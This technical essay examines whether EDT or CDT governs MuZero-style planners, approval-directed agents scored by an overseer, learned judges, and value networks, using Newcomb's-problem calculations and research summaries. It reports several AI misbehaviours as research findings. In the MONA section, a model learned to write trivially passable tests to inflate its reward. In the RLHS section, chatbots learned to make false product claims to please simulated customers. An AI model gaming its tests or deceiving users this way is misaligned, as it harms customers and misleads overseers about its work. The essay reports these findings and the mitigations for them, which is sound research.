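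Conditioning on the action leads to cooperation here and intervening leads to defection, so the planner seems to set the decision rule. But Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that cooperates even though it has no model of itself and updates only on what it observes. One of its hypotheses is that the environment copies whatever it does. Under that hypothesis, the same calculation leads to cooperation, although this agent treats its cooperation as causing the other's. More generally, a planner that received the self-predicting agent's forecasts as an ordinary environment model would make the same choices as that agent, as the causal planner did with Everitt and colleagues' merged model.

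Meulemans and colleagues compare MuZero to some of their agents, which search a few steps ahead, use their model of themselves to predict what they will do after that, and then learn to predict the improved choices. MuZero's policy prior and value network have a similar role, but MuZero does not treat a proposed action as evidence about what kind of agent it is. If two copies of MuZero played the prisoner's dilemma with separate random numbers, each would calculate that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever their shared policy is. By Bell and colleagues' argument, they could settle only on a policy close to constant defection.

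Exploration would cause the same trouble for the self-predicting agents. In the example, they consider only deterministic policies, under which two copies always make the same move. If one agent defected at random while the other cooperated, both would conclude that they were not copies. The value of c would fall to 0, and they would defect from then on. They keep cooperating only because neither ever tries defecting alone.

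An agent's untested beliefs can justify almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy look best to it and never conflict with what it observes. For instance, an agent might believe that departing from its policy would be evidence that it lives in a universe with very low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration as a remedy, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true, but they leave open how to adapt this to their agents. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two copies that drew their hypotheses separately could make different moves, which would end their cooperation.

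## Rewards from an evaluator with its own decision theory

An agent's reward can also come from an evaluator, a person or program that scores what the agent does. An evaluator that scores acts by expected utility has to interpret "if the agent does a", just as the agent does. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) proved whose decision theory determines the agent's choices when the evaluator's differs from the agent's.

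He calls such agents approval-directed, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. One argument for this design is that developers don't have to commit in advance to a decision theory that may turn out to be wrong, because Hugh can judge each situation as it arises. The argument holds only if Arthur's choices follow Hugh's decision theory rather than Arthur's own.

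### Two formulas for each party

Oesterheld's causal model has five variables:

- **A** is the agent's action.
- **H** is the history of the environment. One part of it can influence the action, and the action can influence another part.
- **O** is what the overseer observes of H.
- **Eᵣ** is extra information, available only to the overseer, about how to calculate the reward.
- **R** is the reward, which the overseer calculates from A, O and Eᵣ.

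The overseer wants to reward the agent according to a utility function U(H), which represents the designer's preferences about the world. Each party can use either theory:

| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sets the reward to | E[U(H) \| eᵣ, a, o] | E[U(H) \| eᵣ, do(a), o] |
| Agent maximises | E[R \| a] | E[R \| do(a)] |

The CDT formula can require an overseer to award an agent a different amount from what she expects it to have won. Suppose an agent has just taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. A CDT overseer who has not seen the money thinks the agent probably found the opaque box empty, and expects it to have won $101,000 on average. But under the CDT formula she must award $501,000. If she awarded $101,000 instead, she would be using EDT's formula, and the agent might learn to take one box, which she considers a mistake. Oesterheld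 says that she uses CDT only if she awards the $501,000.

### Scoring the world or scoring the act

Suppose first that the overseer sees the money. The act then tells her nothing more about utility, and her two formulas give the same reward:

E[U | eᵣ, a, o] = E[U | eᵣ, do(a), o] = E[U | eᵣ, o]

Alternatively, someone might secretly invest the money in things the designer values, where the overseer cannot see the results. Her observations then add nothing to what the act tells her:

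E[U | eᵣ, a, o] = E[U | eᵣ, a] and E[U | eᵣ, do(a), o] = E[U | eᵣ, do(a)]

The proofs use the law of total expectation. Under this law, the average of the estimates one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by probability, equals one's current estimate. For example, someone who thinks rain is 30% likely cannot expect tomorrow's forecast to raise that figure on average.

When the overseer sees the payoff, the agent's theory prevails:

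1. Both of her formulas give the same reward for any given observation, so it makes no difference which one she uses.
2. The agent does not yet know what she will observe, so it averages the reward over the possibilities. An EDT agent weights them by P(eᵣ, o | a), and a CDT agent by P(eᵣ, o | do(a)).
3. By the law of total expectation, these averages equal E[U | a] and E[U | do(a)]. The law covers the second case too, because intervening on the action still leaves an ordinary probability distribution.

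When she sees only the act, her own theory prevails:

1. The reward depends only on the act and on her extra information eᵣ.
2. In the model, the act is neither a cause of eᵣ nor evidence about it. An EDT agent and a CDT agent therefore expect the same reward for each act.
3. Averaged over eᵣ, that reward is E[U | a] if the overseer uses EDT and E[U | do(a)] if she uses CDT.

### The eight cases in Newcomb's problem

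The table shows the rewards the agent expects when these results are applied to Newcomb's problem, again with a 90% accurate predictor and a 50% prior probability that the box is full.

| Overseer sees | Agent | Overseer | One box | Both boxes | Whole system follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | CDT | EDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT |
| Payoff | CDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT |
| Payoff | EDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT |
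| Payoff | EDT | CDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT |
| Act alone | CDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT |
| Act alone | CDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT |
| Act alone | EDT | EDT | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT |
| Act alone | EDT | CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT |

In the fifth row, a CDT agent takes one box. It still believes that its choice doesn't affect the contents and that taking both boxes would bring in $1,000 more. But it maximises the score, and its choice does affect the score. When the overseer sees it take one box, she infers that the million is probably there and awards $900,000.

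The last row shows the reverse case. The EDT agent treats taking both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty, but the overseer's score doesn't reflect that evidence, so the agent takes both.

### Overseers who see part of the outcome

Oesterheld proves nothing about overseers who learn from both the act and the world, but advises giving them the same decision theory as the agent. The proofs support this advice, because when the two theories match, the result follows from the law of total expectation alone, whatever the overseer observes.

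The following example, which is not from the paper, shows what can happen when they differ. Suppose the overseer sees the act and receives a report on whether the box was full, and the report is right 90% of the time.

An EDT overseer who sees the agent take one box starts with a 90% probability that the box was full. A report of "full" raises this to 98.8%, and a report of "empty" lowers it to 50%. A CDT agent thinks each report is equally likely, so it expects the overseer's probability to average 74.4%, for a reward of about $744,000.

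| Accuracy of report | CDT agent, EDT overseer | EDT agent, CDT overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | One box: $900,000; both: $101,000 | One box: $500,000; both: $501,000 |
| 90% | One box: $744,000; both: $257,000 | One box: $756,000; both: $245,000 |
| 100% | One box: $500,000; both: $501,000 | One box: $900,000; both: $101,000 |

Both pairs take one box at any accuracy from 52% to 99.98%, so neither the agent's theory nor the overseer's consistently determines the choice. This is because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held 5 and the opaque box held 10 or nothing, the overseer's theory would determine the choice when accuracy is below about 89.5%, and the agent's would above that.

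### What the proofs assume

The overseer must know everything the agent knows. Suppose the agent has seen that the opaque box is empty, but the overseer, who follows EDT and scores only the act, has not. She still awards $900,000 for taking only the opaque box, so the agent does so even though it knows the box is empty.

The score must also be an expected utility. Arbital's article gives an example of a score that isn't. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across, so he drives across however terrible a collapse would be. To prevent this, Hugh's ratings would have to reflect how bad each outcome is. Oesterheld also sets aside overseers who reward a kind of act for its own sake, regardless of its consequences.

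The results cover a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. Oesterheld assumes that the agent follows CDT or EDT and has finished learning about the world. He leaves open which theory describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms. His causal graphs also exclude purely logical connections, such as the one between two copies of a program, though he expects the results to extend to them.

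### Planners trained on observed payoffs

Oesterheld does not apply his results to planners with learned reward models, so what follows extends them. Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero on observed rewards, and whatever computes those rewards is in the position of an overseer who sees the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, it would count the money, so its decision theory would make no difference.

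According to the proof, the agent's decision theory should then determine its choice, but MuZero's planner has no decision theory in the sense the proof requires. Oesterheld's agent chooses whether to weight possible observations by P(o | a) or P(o | do(a)). MuZero's reward network returns a forecast that is already averaged, with each payoff weighted by how often it followed the act in the training data. The planner therefore takes one box if those data record choices that the predictor foresaw, and favours both boxes if they record random acts that the predictor could not foresee.

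The result therefore rules out the reward function as the source of the decision rule in this case, but the model and its data remain possible sources. It does not show how the forecasts change during training, which matters if a predictor reads the agent's policy.

### Planners with a learned judge

Planners built on language models often get their scores from a learned judge. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, identifies the evaluation function as the main difference between these methods. Some judges score intermediate steps and others score the final answer. Even a judge that reads the final answer scores something the agent produced, so it does not count as an overseer who sees the world unless someone also tests the answer.

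*WebOperator* (2025) describes a tree search for agents that use websites. A judge gives each candidate action a value between 0 and 1, based on the task, the pages seen so far and the action itself. The judge does this before the agent acts, so the value cannot be based on the action's result.

If a judge like this estimates expected utility, it corresponds to an overseer who scores the act alone. The planner only ranks scores the judge has already computed, so by the substitution test the decision rule would be in the judge. A developer who intended the planner to follow CDT would get an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the judge's scores were evidential.

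WebOperator's judge may fit neither theory. It works from a checklist of expected steps, so it may reward an action for resembling the right kind of step, regardless of the action's likely consequences.

### Where a judge gets its theory

Developers can train an evaluator on recorded results. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a model that learns from past actions to predict the reward of a new action before the action is run. The model scores machine-learning programs, whose results depend on the code and not on who chose it, so its causal and evidential forecasts should be the same.

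In a Newcomblike problem, the reward a judge learns to give would depend on its training data. If it were trained on records of similar agents' own choices, which MacDermott and colleagues match with EDT, it would learn to award $101,000 for taking both boxes, which is also the CDT overseer's honest estimate. To make it award $501,000 instead, the developers would need to train it on results from randomly assigned acts or on ratings from people who reason causally. Training a judge to predict accurately what agents win by their own choices therefore favours EDT.

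A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, and it may favour a particular decision theory. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a test with 407 questions about reasoning in decision theory and a further 130 about a model's attitudes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the reasoning questions correctly. The attitude questions include whether the model recommends taking one box. According to Epoch AI, they have no objectively correct answers and do not count towards the score. So even if a model knows exactly what each theory recommends, its score does not reveal which recommendation it would reward.

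### Keeping outcomes from the judge, or showing them

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices should have her assign rewards before she makes new observations. These rewards are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) imposes a similar rule for a different reason: to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high rewards by undermining the evaluation. The agent maximises only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The approval must not depend on what the action led to.

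In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the problem can return if approval depends on outcomes.

MONA optimises one step at a time, so it fits Oesterheld's restriction to single decisions. But if the immediate reward is an observed payoff, the agent's total reward combines that observation with the evaluator's judgement of the act. Oesterheld's proofs do not establish whether the agent's or the evaluator's decision theory prevails if the two differ.

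In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to make false claims about products. When the customer saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating the chatbot, both satisfaction and value improved. Oesterheld's model excludes this kind of deception by assuming that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

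A simulated outcome is a prediction, though, and it depends on how the simulator handles conditionals. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), a language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and the language model scores the predictions. If a prediction showed the money from Newcomb's boxes, the language model would only have to count it, and the choice would depend on whether the world model's forecasts were causal or evidential. If it showed the agent walking away with a closed box, the language model would have to estimate the contents, and its own decision theory would matter again.

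## How much the policy and value networks decide

MuZero's policy prior guides the search, and its value network estimates the return beyond the last simulated step. If these two networks already determine the agent's choice, the hand-written search and the learned dynamics may add little to it.

### Removing the search

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what search contributes to MuZero by removing it from different stages of training and use. They ran the tests on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and the control of simulated bodies. In the scores below, 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of full MuZero.

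| Where the agent uses full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Throughout | 100% |

The agent that scored 90.3% took its test actions directly from the policy prior. MuZero therefore keeps most of its performance when the planner is removed after training, though similar scores do not prove that the two versions choose the same actions. Search during the test mattered most in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

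Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even when an exact simulator replaced the learned dynamics. In Sokoban, which has five actions, an agent that used five passes to try each action once and then picked the one with the highest value played much worse than one that followed the prior. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors about actions the agent rarely takes.

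In the substitution test, swapping one thorough maximiser for another should not change the choice if the forecasts are accurate. With MuZero's networks, the swap changes the choices a great deal, but the new choices are just worse, and there is no sign that the agent has moved between EDT and CDT.

### How strongly the prior pulls on the search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the visit counts of such a search approximate. Let y(a) be the share of visits that go to action a. The search approximately finds the shares that maximise

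Σₐ Q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(P, y), with λ = c√N ÷ (|A| + N)

KL(P, y) measures how much the shares differ from the prior P, |A| is the number of actions, N is the number of passes, and c is the slowly growing factor in MuZero's selection score. The penalty λ shrinks as the search gets longer. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that all actions have the same selection score at the exact solution.

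For two actions that the search has already tried, setting the shares equal gives a simple threshold. The search visits the prior's favourite, A, more often than B unless

Q(B) − Q(A) > 2λ × [P(A) − P(B)]

Suppose the policy network gives action A a prior of 80% and action B a prior of 20%. On MuZero's value scale of 0 to 1, B's value then has to exceed A's by about 0.20 for a search of 50 passes to choose B, and by about 0.05 for a search of 800.

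Suppose MuZero faces Newcomb's problem with 800 passes and a prior of 80% for one box. If it uses the causal forecasts of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, about 635 passes go to "one box". Equal forecasts would give 640, so the extra $1,000 shifts only about five passes. If the prior is instead 80% for both boxes and the forecasts are the evidential $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, about 770 passes go to "one box". The prior outweighs the small causal difference but not the large evidential one. An agent whose prior favors one box could therefore keep taking one box after a developer had given it accurate causal forecasts.

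The prior can also keep an action out of the search. Suppose the search has tried only the favoured action, which has a rescaled value of 1, and counts untried actions as worth 0. It then never tries an action with a prior below about 13% in 50 passes, or below about 3% in 800. Grill and colleagues warn that the search may need a very large number of passes to try some actions even once. MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root to encourage exploration (Unverzagt, 2023, *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*).

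### Forecasts for actions the agent rarely takes

There is a good reason to let the prior restrict the search. He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so confounding by hidden random events could not explain the errors.

They first compared the rewards each model predicted for its own agent's behaviour with the true rewards. The predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew with every further step. The longest horizons tested were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths used to train the models.

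The next test covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching such a model more deeply would not help, because the model does not predict high rewards for the better policy.

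He et al. then tested whether the learned dynamics alone could support planning. They replaced the value network's estimates with estimates from random play simulated inside the model, and the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

With the prior restored, search in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with a perfect model did. In Breakout, it did not beat the prior. The complete agents, which also used their value networks, played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments, so part of that gain may come from the value network. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior steers the search towards sequences that the model predicts more accurately.

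These errors limit what the forecasts can show about decision theory. The substitution test requires models that accurately estimate either P(o | a) or P(o | do(a)), and MuZero's forecast may match neither probability for an act that the agent almost never performs.

Unverzagt uses noughts and crosses to show how much exploration can help. An agent that plays both sides well never reaches the positions that follow a bad move. After 1,000 rounds of training, such an agent made about 340 bad decisions across all possible positions in the game. When Unverzagt had the agent begin each training game with more random moves and return to its normal policy at a random point, the number of bad decisions fell to 0.8 on average. The value network learned results only from the part of each game that followed the normal policy, so its estimates still described good play, but from many more positions.

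### What the hidden states contain

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to get five stones in a row) and three Atari games. They trained it together with a decoder, a network that converts hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen.

In the board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones for many simulated moves, though they blurred after about 20. In the Atari games, the decoded images got much worse after five steps, the number MuZero simulates in training, and small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred or vanished. Since training the decoder also shapes the hidden states, an ordinary MuZero agent's states may contain even less information about the board or screen.

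The search trees also included impossible events. In one Gomoku tree, the search placed a stone on an occupied point and continued after one side had won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurred. But in a separate test, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. A search can therefore return a useful value even when it passes through impossible positions.

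Guei and colleagues attribute part of MuZero's strength to averaging. In Go, the average of 15 or 30 values along a simulated path was much closer to the right answer than a single value, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. Averaging does not remove the error in a confounded forecast, such as the inflated value of hugging a bear, because that error goes in the same direction each time. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but searches of several thousand passes reduced scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

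### Value equivalence

A theory called value equivalence explains why a model can be useful without describing the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define a model as properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

v̂_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

where v_π is the policy's true value and v̂_π is its value inside the model. If Π contains every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. The model can still be wrong about almost everything else. In one experiment on a grid of four rooms, a model moved the agent diagonally, which the environment does not allow, yet gave every policy its correct value.

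The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from Π, because that policy might be the only optimal one. Grimm and colleagues show that a slightly simplified version of MuZero's loss limits the model's error for a single policy, the one the agent currently follows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the loss has no term with a separate target for the model's transitions.

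Correct values for one policy say little about the separate acts. Suppose an agent takes one box in 90% of its games against a predictor that foresees its acts with 90% accuracy. Two models could then agree about the policy and disagree about what to do:

| Model | One box | Both boxes | Value of the agent's policy | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the agent's records | $900,000 | $101,000 | $820,100 | One box |
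| Matches only the policy's value | $800,000 | $1,001,000 | $820,100 | Both boxes |

MuZero's loss is stricter, because it compares the predicted reward with the reward that followed the particular act. Given enough games of both kinds, training would rule out the second model. But the rarer an act becomes, the less the data constrain its forecast. If the agent never takes an act, nothing in training ties the forecast for that act to either the causal or the evidential quantity, so there is no settled answer about which one it represents.

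Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies by storing earlier versions of the agent and training the model to predict their policies' values too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score on 57 Atari games.

### Models of random environments

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) asked whether losses like MuZero's recover correct models and values when the environment is random. They found that it depends on whether the model is also random.

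They found no such bias for a deterministic model. They also proved that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model of hidden states can predict one-step values correctly even in a random environment. The hidden state then represents an average. For example, a closed box that holds $1,000,000 with probability 90% can become a state worth $900,000, although no real box contains that amount.

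If the model samples its predictions at random, the loss has a bias. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 60% and otherwise nothing, and the model can adjust only the probability q that it assigns to the 10. Training draws one outcome from the model and one from the environment, and penalises the squared difference between their values. The average loss is

q × 0.4 × 100 + (1 − q) × 0.6 × 100 = 60 − 20q

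This is lowest at q = 1, so the trained model predicts that the gamble always pays. A planner choosing between the gamble and a sure 7 would gamble, although the gamble is worth only 6. More data would not help, and the mistake involves no confounder.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting the variance of the model's own predictions, which here is 100q(1 − q). The corrected loss, 60 − 120q + 100q², is lowest at the true probability, q = 0.6.

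Even a perfect stochastic model does not fully solve the problem, because the MuZero loss can also teach the value network the wrong values. The loss pairs a position drawn from the model with a result from a separately drawn real position. In the example, the network would learn a value near 6 for both the winning and the losing outcome, so a planner could not distinguish them. *λ-models* (2023) had already argued that MuZero's value learning could miss the correct solution even under favourable assumptions. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value network with an ordinary method that uses real positions.

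In tests on simulated bodies, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of a humanoid and made less difference for a dog. The original MuZero avoids these two biases because its dynamics function is deterministic. Stochastic MuZero learns its chance probabilities from the codes of real observations, so the example with the gamble does not apply to it directly.

### Values that presuppose past conduct

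A value estimate depends on the agent as well as the world, because it predicts how much reward will follow if the agent keeps behaving as it did in the training data. If the agent would now behave differently, the estimate can change an earlier choice.

Suppose an agent can pay $200,000 to enter a room with Newcomb's two boxes, or stay outside and pay nothing. The predictor is 90% accurate. In the past, the agent took both boxes in 90% of its games, so its value network learned to value the room at 0.1 × $900,000 + 0.9 × $101,000 = $180,900. Since then, the agent's reward forecasts have become accurate, and it would now take one box if it entered.

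| How the agent evaluates the room | Expected winnings | After the fee | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search stops at the door and uses the value network | $180,900 | −$19,100 | Stay out |
| Search continues to the boxes | $900,000 | $700,000 | Enter |

An EDT agent that knew it would take one box would enter. A CDT agent that knew it would take both boxes would expect $101,000 and stay out. An observer who saw the EDT agent stay out might therefore think that it followed CDT, although its forecasts for the boxes are evidential and it stayed out because its prediction of its own behavior was outdated.

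MuZero would normally search beyond the door in such a short game. In a longer game, the boxes could lie beyond the end of the search, and only the value network's estimate could account for them. An agent that always stayed out would also collect no new games that could correct that estimate.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control. Its planner chooses the real actions, while its value network estimates the return a separate learned policy would get. The network overestimated that policy's value by 15% when a simulated one-legged robot had to stand and by 2,159% when a humanoid had to run. The planner rarely visited the states the learned policy would have reached, so the agent collected little data that could correct these errors.

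Lin and colleagues reduced the mismatch by keeping the learned policy closer to the planner's actions. Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, went further by using more observed rewards in the value targets, lowering value estimates on which several networks disagreed, and giving the planner's actions from successful episodes more weight in training the policy. The average return rose from 98 to 387 in a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 in a hurdles task, but fell from 852 to 658 in a running task. They did not change the design of the world model or the planner's optimisation method.

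Taking the planner out of training does not solve the problem either. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 trained without its planner underestimated values and predicted nearly the same value for every episode. MuZero has a smaller mismatch than TD-MPC2 because its values come from games played by the whole agent, including the search, but its estimates can still lag when the policy changes.

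### The search as a source of training targets

One could conclude that MuZero's decision rule lies in its trained networks. The policy prior alone reproduces most of the agent's performance, and during a search it can exclude an action before the model has predicted anything about it. The value network's estimates can determine the first move, and they rest on an assumption about how the agent will choose later moves.

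The search produced the prior's training targets, so one can view the prior as a record of what earlier searches favoured. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, an agent with the same kind of networks but trained only on one-step targets reached 46.7%, compared with 90.3% for the agent trained with full search.

The earlier example with 800 passes shows how the search can overcome a habit. The prior for taking one box was 80%, and the causal forecasts favoured taking both by $1,000. Each search raises the odds of taking both boxes by about 4%. If training fits the prior exactly to each result before the next search, the prior for both boxes reaches 50% after roughly 30 rounds and keeps rising, provided the forecasts stay the same and the search keeps trying both acts. If the prior for both boxes had started at 1% and no noise had been added, the search might never have tried that act, and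 the training target would have repeated the old habit.

The reply is right about where the habit came from, but the search code is still not the source of a causal or evidential rule. During training, the search ranks forecasts and the prior learns from that ranking, so it learns to take one box if the forecasts are evidential and both if they are causal. If a developer then deletes the search and the dynamics function, the agent will keep making the same choice without calculating what would happen under either act.

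In a finished agent with a strong prior, the decision rule is largely in the trained networks. While the agent is still learning, the world model's forecasts can change the rule through the search. The substitution test can give different results in these two cases, so a tester who swaps the model should also retrain the prior before recording the agent's choice. Replacing the prior with equal probabilities would be quicker, but when He and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search could not play at all.
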